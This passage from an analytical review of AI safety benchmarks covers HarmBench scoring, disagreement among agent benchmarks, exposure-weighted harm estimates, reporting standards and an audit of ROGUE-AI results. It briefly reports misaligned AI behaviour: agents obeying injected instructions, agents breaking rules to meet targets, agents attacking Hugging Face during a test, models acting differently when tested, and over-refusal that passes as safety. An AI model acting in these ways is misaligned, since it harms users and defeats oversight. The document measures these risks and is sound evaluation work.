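| Seven, by category of harm | 0.255 | 77% |
| One θ, copyright left out | 0.293 | 75% |
| Two, copyright left out | 0.278 | 76% |

Three abilities predicted the hidden results better than one in every repetition, so HarmBench measures more than a single tendency. Copyright is the most distinct ability, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.60 with the abilities on direct and contextual requests, which have a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. Without the copyright questions, a second ability adds only about one percentage point, so a single score would summarise the remaining questions almost as well.

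Copyright makes up 100 of the 398 questions, so two models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that refuses all 298 other requests but reproduces every copyrighted text would score 75%, the same as a model that reproduces no copyrighted text but complies with 100 of the other requests, which include some about chemical weapons and hacking.

Mixing the three kinds of question can also distort comparisons between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall score, the two companies' models still differed on 13 individual questions. Only one of these differences remained when the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of question. The companies' models may still differ in other ways, because the matching uses the same questions and could hide real differences.

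The result applies to HarmBench as HELM scores it. The researchers counted a pass only when both of HELM's judge models gave full marks, and they did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own scoring program. Models from the same company also share training methods, so the 81 models provide less evidence than 81 independently trained models would.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

The survey of 40 agent benchmarks by Li and colleagues includes one of the few direct comparisons of safety rankings for agents. They tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm consists of harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break legal or ethical rules to meet a performance target.

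Li and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so these four agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The researchers conclude that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgments about safety.

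W is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right, because two of the benchmarks barely separate the models. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models had no failures and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain much of their ranking.

The AgentDojo column may also run in the wrong direction, since it is one minus a "security" score that may already count successful attacks. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the survey gives about 0.19 with the column as printed and 0.56 with it reversed. The second figure would be significant (p ≈ 0.01), but mainly because Grok would then be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, chance could easily explain the remaining agreement. Reversing the column would also change the direction of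 the strongest link between any two benchmarks in the study. As printed, the scores show that models that resist injection better tend to break more rules on ODCV-Bench, but after a reversal they would tend to break fewer. W = 0.10 is therefore not a safe figure to rely on until someone checks how the test software defines "security".

Some of the disagreements do not depend on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 6% on AgentHarm, but Gemini broke the rules in 45% of its ODCV-Bench runs and Claude in 12%, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick followed injected instructions in 42% of InjecAgent cases, while no other model exceeded 2%, yet it had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. A firm's choice between these models would depend on which risk it worried about.

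### Should different risks rank models alike?

Benchmark scores need not predict safe behaviour in use. Ignoring instructions hidden in a web page and staying honest under pressure to meet a target are different skills, and training could improve one without the other. Improving a model's score on refusal tests can even worsen its score on over-refusal tests, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal and the worst possible score on over-refusal.

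Disagreement between tests of different risks is therefore not evidence against either test, but it complicates any single ranking from safest to least safe, because the order will depend on which risks are included and how much each one counts. Disagreement between tests of the same risk is more worrying, but Li and colleagues had only one such pair, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. That pair shows very little about agreement, because one test's column of results is doubtful and the other test recorded almost no failures.

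A combined score can still be useful when its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, but the total is useful as a summary of the baby's condition. A combined safety score could similarly help with a particular decision, but someone would have to choose the weights for that decision.

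### Weighting failures by exposure

One way to choose the weights is by how often each situation comes up in use. Yu and colleagues, in their review of 210 benchmarks, propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real queries in that category:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The calculation uses refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, it gives these results.

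| Category | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Expected harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |

The refusal rates for the last two categories are only about four percentage points apart, but the expected number of harmful answers is almost ten times as high for sexual content. (The main text of the paper swaps the figures for these two categories. Those above follow from the formula and match the paper's appendix.)

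Yu and colleagues note that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a single category but can fail when categories are added together. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%, so Claude looks slightly safer. When the results are weighted by prevalence, Claude would give about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests.

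These figures do not show that Llama is the safer model. The weights reflect how often something happens, not how much it matters, so an explicit story counts the same as advice on building a bomb. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to refuse as those real users send. WildChat's users may not resemble a hospital's or a school's, which is why Yu and colleagues present the figures as an illustration.

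A perfect refusal rate gives an expected frequency of zero harmful answers, which is too optimistic. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm request in the benchmark, of which there were probably about 90, judging by the published rates. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3% on such requests, or up to 17 harmful answers per million queries of all kinds.

### From frequency to damage

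Yu and colleagues use the same multiplication to estimate financial costs, for example from copyright lawsuits. They start with GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on HarmBench's copyright requests when a jailbreak is added. They assume that 1% of queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim, and that a medium-sized platform handles about 3.65 million queries a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

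The calculation is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. The benchmark's failure rate is probably the most accurately known number in it. The 1% covers all jailbreak attempts because nobody knows how many concern copyright. The 0.2% is the number of copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, though many infringements never prompt a notice. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the rare, very large awards. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000.

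In Yu and colleagues' example benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the result depends mostly on how many teenagers each chatbot reaches. For conversations about suicide attempts that caused an injury, they estimate that the total potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A public health agency deciding where to act first needs this total. But the estimate assumes that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers as Claude does. Per conversation, the estimated harm from the OpenAI model is about 30% lower, and this is the figure a parent needs when choosing a chatbot.

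These estimates are rough. They depend on an assumed number of conversations per month, and the judge model that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. The figures for Google's Gemini also look inconsistent, because the paper's formula gives about 7,800 relevant conversations a month for its stated 10% share of users, but the paper lists 14,000.

Some safety researchers object to this whole approach, arguing that AI systems fail through interactions between software, people and organisations, so multiplying the failure rates of separate parts can give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers there still use such estimates to compare risks and find the largest, then add safety margins. This is a good defence of using the method to set priorities, but a weaker defence of using the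 result as a forecast, because engineers in those industries can check their estimates against long records of failures in use.

### Comparing tests with what happens in use

Exposure weighting assumes that a failure rate from a test carries over to use, so it cannot show whether this is true. Checking the assumption would require test scores for several systems, along with counts of the tasks each system did in use and the harms that followed, with harm defined the same way throughout. Li and colleagues report that benchmark results for agents have not been validated against incidents in deployment. Public incident records alone could not provide this validation because they do not count the tasks that went well.

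Developers could do much of this work, because they have logs of what their systems do. But a convincing study would need more than two or three systems. If test scores were unrelated to safety in use, three systems would still rank in the same order on both about one time in six. With five systems, the chance would be one in 120.

Bad test results are also often hard to check against real use, because developers respond to them by adding safeguards. When a study found that one of Amazon's models gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, the company added filters and monitoring. If nobody ever misuses the model in this way, the safeguards may have worked, or the test may have exaggerated the danger. The test was useful either way because it led Amazon to act, but nobody can now observe what the model would have done without the safeguards.

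A test can also miss harm that occurs during it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and a score that counted only completed tasks would not have reflected the attack. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) use single, isolated exchanges. Results from these tests may not predict how a model behaves in the long conversations people often have with chatbots, or when agents take many steps. Only 79 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because few researchers have checked how such scores relate to harm.

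Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design bridges to carry more than the expected load. This makes sense when conditions in use are likely to be harder than the test, for instance because real attackers adapt. But it doesn't work for a benchmark such as ROGUE-AI, whose harm rate is probably already far above the rate in ordinary work.

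A firm can check a benchmark's prediction for its own agent without waiting for a large study. If the benchmark implies harm in 3% of the firm's tasks, there should be about 30 harms in the first 1,000 tasks. Fewer than 20 or more than 40 would be hard to explain by chance. This assumes that the tasks are reasonably independent and that someone checks the results closely enough to notice subtle harms, such as a file sent to the wrong place, as well as obvious ones, such as an emptied database.

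## What should a benchmark report say, and does saying it help?

To compare its own agent's record with a benchmark score, a firm needs to know what the benchmark tested, what permissions the agent had and which runs are missing from the average. Benchmark papers often omit even simpler facts. Li and colleagues tabulated 45 agent safety benchmarks and related resources, and 26 lacked a figure for the number of tasks, the number of tools or both.

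Several groups have proposed standards for benchmark reports. They mostly agree on the statistics but differ on what a report should disclose about coverage and labels, and some don't address what a reader may conclude.

### What existing proposals require

Li and colleagues recommend that every report on an agent safety benchmark include at least eight items:

1. Where the danger comes from, and how much authority the agent has
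2. How realistic the environment is, from simulated tools to live systems
3. A measure that combines safety with useful work
4. How often the agent refuses harmless tasks
5. Harm scores weighted by severity
6. Variation between repeated runs, with 95% confidence intervals
7. How the makers checked any judge model
8. How closely the scores follow general capability

Measuring useful work and refusals of harmless tasks keeps a developer from presenting an agent that does nothing as safe. Of the 40 core benchmarks in the survey, 24 report only safety, and only one measures refusals of harmless tasks. Only two weight harm by severity. The choice of weights can decide a ranking, so publishing the number of failures at each severity level is more useful than a weighted score because readers can apply their own weights.

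The list has no item for the situations a benchmark leaves out, the source of its cases, the claims its score supports, or a plain definition of the score. One sentence defining AgentDojo's "security" score would have removed the doubt about Li and colleagues' own comparison of 12 models.

Yu and colleagues, in their review of 210 benchmarks, focus more on what readers might wrongly infer. They recommend a limitations section that lists the risks a benchmark excludes and its assumptions about use. A jailbreak benchmark could state, for example, that it does not test manipulation over several turns. They also recommend writing "observed frequency" instead of "probability", and explaining whose values decide what counts as harm, such as those of experts, policymakers or the people affected. Small changes in wording can alter a safety judgment, so the report should record the exact model version,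 the date of access, the system prompt, the judge and the grading rubric to let others repeat the test.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a third proposal, a tool called BenchRisk. In BenchRisk, a benchmark fails when it gives users faulty information for a real decision. The paper lists 57 ways this can happen and 196 ways to prevent it or limit the damage, all collected from the documentation of 26 benchmarks. Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points according to how much its precautions reduce severity multiplied by likelihood.

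For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts how often developers can run it. The researchers judged that this makes the failure 70% less likely, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.6 points. WinoGrande, a reasoning test without this restriction, earns none. BenchRisk adds up the points in five categories: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 benchmarks still had significant risks in at least one category.

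These scores depend heavily on judgment. When five of the researchers separately assessed the bias benchmark BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, for a kappa of 0.53. McGregor and colleagues expect fewer errors when makers score their own benchmarks, because makers know them best. But makers also benefit from a high score, so someone else should check it.

BenchRisk also shows a conflict between keeping a test secret and letting readers inspect it. It gives AILuminate points for withholding its evaluator, because developers could otherwise build the evaluator into the systems being tested, but withholding it also prevents readers from checking how the evaluator grades answers. Benchmark makers can partly resolve this by publishing the coverage grid, the grading rubric and a few sample cases while keeping the rest private.

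Official guidance is less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what was tested.

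In July, guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still linked to that initial draft. The network's guidance excludes agent evaluations, adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, so it may help someone run a test but gives no advice on what they can claim from the score. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, addresses part of that problem. It warns about reports that confuse different notions of performance or misstate their uncertainty. In its analysis of results from 22 language models, a family of statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods, but all three benchmarks used measured capability.

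In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and built a platform to fill in reports automatically with whatever developers, testers and benchmark makers have published. The platform fully describes where each score comes from. For example, it expands "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to specify that the score is accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. A HarmBench entry could likewise show whether the score includes the copyright questions, which make up a quarter of that test.

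Reuel and colleagues compare their cards with 15 earlier tools, including STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports. They judge that STREAM covers part of what a report should contain, but not records of individual runs or descriptions of the benchmarks. Their own tool gets full marks in all six columns of the comparison, but this is less impressive because they chose the columns.

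| Proposal | On coverage | On labels | On permitted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Source of danger, authority, realism | Severity weights, checks on judge models | Nothing specific |
| Yu and colleagues | Excluded risks, assumptions about use | Basis of severity levels, whose values they reflect | "Observed frequency", not "probability" |
| McGregor and colleagues | Points for comprehensiveness | Points for correctness and consistency | Points for intelligibility |
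| Reuel and colleagues | Exact subset and metric behind a score | How the makers validated the scoring | A path from each claim to its evidence |

None of these is designed for benchmarks built from incidents, whose reports also need to cover where the incidents came from and how many mechanisms appear only once. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recommends naming the source incident of every test case, but naming an incident does not explain why the benchmark's makers chose it.

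### One form for an incident-grounded benchmark

The form below combines these proposals and adds what they lack. Each field guards against a particular mistake.

| Field | What to write | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | One sentence with the result and the conditions of the test | Taking a harm rate in a test for the rate in use |
| Unsupported claims | The likeliest misreadings, one by one | Taking a good score for a guarantee |
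| System | Model, harness, permissions, filters and settings | Crediting a model with the work of a filter |
| Coverage grid | The features chosen, the cases in each cell and every empty cell | Assuming that untested situations are safe |
| Incidents | Their sources and the rule for choosing among them | Taking the mix of cases for the mix of failures in use |
| Classes seen once | Their number, and the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new class | Treating the list of mechanisms as complete |
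| Severity | Rubric, failures at each level, annotator agreement and break-even weight | Trusting a ranking that a different label or weight would reverse |
| Interval | A 95% interval and the sources of uncertainty it includes | Reading a chance difference as a real one |
| Missing runs | Their number, the reasons and the best and worst cases | Taking a subset for the whole |
| Useful work | Harmless tasks completed and refused | Calling an agent safe because it does nothing |
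| Version and review date | Versions of the model, cases and judge, and a date for the next check | Applying an old result to a changed system |

"Not measured" is an acceptable and often informative entry. If a tester who has never graded severity writes it, readers will know that the score counts a misfiled document the same as an emptied database. Reuel and colleagues also designed their cards so that a partly complete record is still useful.

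The tester already has the information for most of the fields. Severity takes the most work, because it requires a rubric and at least two people to apply it. Listing the empty cells takes no extra work, but a grid with millions of combinations is too large to print. In that case, the tester can show the two or three features that matter most in the report and publish the rest as data.

The review date matters more for incident-grounded benchmarks than for most others. The class sizes in ROGUE-AI's catalogue suggest that it was gaining roughly one new class of incident a month. A benchmark that covered every known class in October could therefore lack about six by the following April, even if the model had not changed.

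### Filling in the form for Claude Sonnet 5.5

The ROGUE-AI researchers tested five models on their 108 replications of 96 incidents, then ran the same tests on a sixth, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Here is the published result on the form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supported claim | In 63 offline replications, the agent did the reported harm in 12% of runs with the hazard and in 1 of 328 control runs |
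| Unsupported claims | It does harm in 12% of ordinary tasks; it would prevent 88% of incidents; it is safer than every earlier model |
| System | Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the researchers' own agent loop, with Anthropic's safety filter active |
| Coverage grid | The full set of 108 fills 38 of 90 combinations of setting and root cause; no breakdown for the 63 |
| Incidents | 253 collected, 199 eligible and 96 rebuilt; a fixed rule selected 55 of the 96 |
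| Classes seen once | 14 of 38, so about a 7% chance that the next incident is of a new class |
| Severity | Not graded; a program records harm or no harm |
| Interval | 9% to 18% |
| Missing runs | 45 of 108 replications: 30 lost to empty replies from the filter and 15 to a setup error |
| Useful work | Not reported for this model |
| Version and review date | Incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026; no review date |

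Some familiar risks fall in the empty cells. The catalogue has no incident of a browser agent acting on the wrong target, or of a customer-service agent doing so, for instance by refunding the wrong person. It has one incident of a personal assistant acting on the wrong target, like the Office-100 agent that sent a salary file to the wrong colleague.

For each class of incident, the fixed rule chose the one or two with the best evidence, starting with companies' own accounts of what went wrong. Companies that investigate their failures and publish the results are therefore probably overrepresented in the tests. The researchers then rebuilt another 41 incidents from the same classes without stating how they chose them. A reader cannot tell whether a different choice would have produced a different harm rate, though this does not make the result wrong.

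The missing runs have the largest effect. If every replication counts equally, the agent's harm rate on the full set would be about 7% if it had done no harm in the missing 45, and about 49% if it had done harm in every run of those 45. Neither extreme is likely, but the published interval of 9% to 18% includes none of this uncertainty.

The harm rate depends on how the report counts the 30 replications that the filter interrupted. An agent that receives an empty reply deletes nothing, so a developer could count all 30 as passes and report a harm rate of about 8% on 93 replications. That rate may be fair to a customer whose product includes the same filter, provided that stopping halfway through a job does no damage, but it would be unfair to a customer who uses the model without the filter. The agent also completed no work in those runs, so a report needs to show how much useful work the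 agent did as well as how much harm.

The filter interrupted the version with the hazard, which suggests that it reacted to something in the hazard. If it reacted mostly to hidden instructions and malicious components, the remaining 63 replications would contain a larger share of ordinary accidents than the full set. A list of the 30 by class would show whether this happened. The 15 replications lost to the setup error are much easier to recover. Rerunning them would cost less than $7 at about 43 cents per replication, the cost of testing the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

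Missing runs can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of runs, but it has results for only 63 of the 108 replications. On those 63, which is the comparison the paper makes, the five earlier models did harm in 15% to 35% of runs. Chance could easily explain the gap of about three percentage points between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the best of them, but not the gap to the worst. Using the earlier models' rates across all 108 replications, which were 18% to 33%, would make Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over the best of them look about twice as large.

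The interval is probably too narrow even for the 63 replications. It is about as wide as 200 independent runs would give, but each replication ran several times, and repeated runs of the same situation tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 63 independent results, and the interval would be about 6% to 22%.

The report should also state under "System" that Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tested model, built the replications, and that a model from another vendor reviewed each one. A model might behave differently in environments it wrote itself, for example because it finds the tasks natural or recognises the style of a test. Nobody knows whether this raised or lowered the harm rate.

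Someone could turn this audit into a headline in which both claims seem to follow from the published numbers:

> Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoids 88% of real-world agent disasters, the best result of any model tested.

The 88% is a share of test runs, not of incidents or disasters, and all the runs took place offline. The lead over the best earlier model could be chance. The headline also omits two-fifths of the replications. A defensible summary is longer, but it still fits in one sentence:

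> In offline replications of reported agent failures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the harm in 12% of runs (95% interval 9% to 18%). But 45 of the 108 replications gave no result, 30 of them because a safety filter returned empty replies.

### Does disclosure change what readers conclude?

A form like this helps only if testers fill it in and readers find it, understand it and change their conclusions. There is reasonable evidence about whether testers fill in such forms, but very little about whether readers change their conclusions because of them.

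Testers mostly do not publish this kind of detail. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt template. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields in their scheme. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

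Some of these gaps may come from the method. The platform relies on databases and software that extracts facts from web pages and papers, so it can miss a setting that a developer mentioned in a long PDF. The corpus also mixes safety tests with tests of mathematics, coding and other abilities. Still, an ordinary customer is unlikely to find a detail that specialised software cannot find.

The interviews behind the cards provide some evidence about what readers want. Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues asked evaluators, engineers and policy specialists which information they considered essential (12 people according to the main text, ten according to the abstract). The platform now has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. But asking people what they find useful does not show whether it helps them draw better conclusions. BenchRisk's intelligibility points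 have the same weakness, because they reflect what experts think of a benchmark's precautions rather than what its users understood.

Published examples don't show whether caveats help either. Microsoft's leaderboard announcement included both a caveat and the word "safest", but we can't tell from it which one customers believed.

An experiment could test whether fuller reporting helps readers. Researchers could randomly assign procurement staff, journalists and officials to see the same result in one of three versions: the score alone, the score with caveats at the end, or the score with its scope beside it. They would then ask each reader whether the result shows that the agent is safe in a situation the benchmark left out. If 60% of those who saw only the score wrongly said yes, about 175 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% in another version. A good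 experiment would also ask about a situation the benchmark did cover, to check whether the caveats just make readers distrust every result.

Without such evidence, the main argument for the form is its other uses. Even if customers ignore the list of missing runs, other testers can use it to repeat the work and critics to catch false claims. The calculations for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were possible only because the researchers had disclosed how many replications were missing and why.

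### Caveats that nobody reads

Warnings that appear in every report soon stop being informative. The usual warning that no test can guarantee safety is true of every benchmark, so readers learn nothing from it about a particular one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 198 included some form of acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer, but only 72 specified their blind spots.

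A useful caveat would be false in another benchmark's report. "Our results may not generalise" could appear in any report, but "52 of the 90 combinations have no incident, including customer-service agents acting on the wrong target" describes only ROGUE-AI's catalogue. Readers can check it, and a developer can look for the missing incidents. The field for unsupported claims can also become boilerplate unless testers use it to list plausible mistakes about the specific result.

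Few customers will read a long appendix, and journalists on a deadline may copy only the headline figure, so the most important limits should appear beside the number. A leaderboard has room for "12% of runs, 63 of 108 cases". Readers can then open the form to learn about the other 45 cases, and open the data if they doubt the form. The cards work in a similar way, letting a reader trace an overall score to the results behind it.

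A short line can still mislead if its author chooses which limits to include. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the missing runs and the offline setting matter most, because both could change a buyer's decision. For a benchmark with complete results but an unreliable judge model, the line should include the judge's error rate. Choosing the limits takes judgment, and the developer of the tested model has an incentive to leave out important ones.

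### Why candid benchmarks may lose

A developer can usually choose which benchmark to cite after seeing the results. If one report calls its model "the safest" and another lists 45 missing cases, the marketing department will prefer the first. This gives makers who want people to use their benchmark a reason to leave the gaps out of their reports.

Developers can make a model look impressive without saying anything false by citing only its best benchmark results. If ten equally safe models took ten unrelated tests, each model would have a 65% chance of coming first on at least one of them. Every developer with a first place could announce it truthfully. The field for missing runs should therefore include whole benchmarks that the developer ran without publishing the results.

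Outsiders rarely contradict such claims. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different settings may explain many of these differences, but a customer who sees only one figure would not know that the figures differ.

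Outside review can reduce the advantage of a confident report, as long as the reviewer can see what the developer left out. Much of the ROGUE-AI audit is already open to such review because the researchers have published the replications and session logs, so an outsider could rerun the 15 failed cases. Only Anthropic can fully explain why its filter stopped the other 30, so a reviewer would need the company's cooperation to check them. A reviewer paid by the developer also has a conflict of interest if the developer can choose a more flattering one next time.

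A public score for benchmarks might also encourage makers to be candid. BenchRisk lets makers compete on something besides the number of companies that cite them, and customers can choose a benchmark with better precautions. But makers could also learn to earn points for precautions that only appear effective. The scores assume that precautions against the same failure work independently, so if two precautions each halve its likelihood, using both reduces it to a quarter. If both depend on the same unreliable judge model, the real reduction may be much smaller.

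Buyers and regulators are best placed to change these incentives, because they can refuse a score reported without its scope. The July 2025 version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories send safety reports on their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Officials can ask about missing runs and demand better answers, which makes them more effective readers than most customers. But a hospital choosing an agent may see only the leaderboard, so it would have to make the completed form a condition of its contract.
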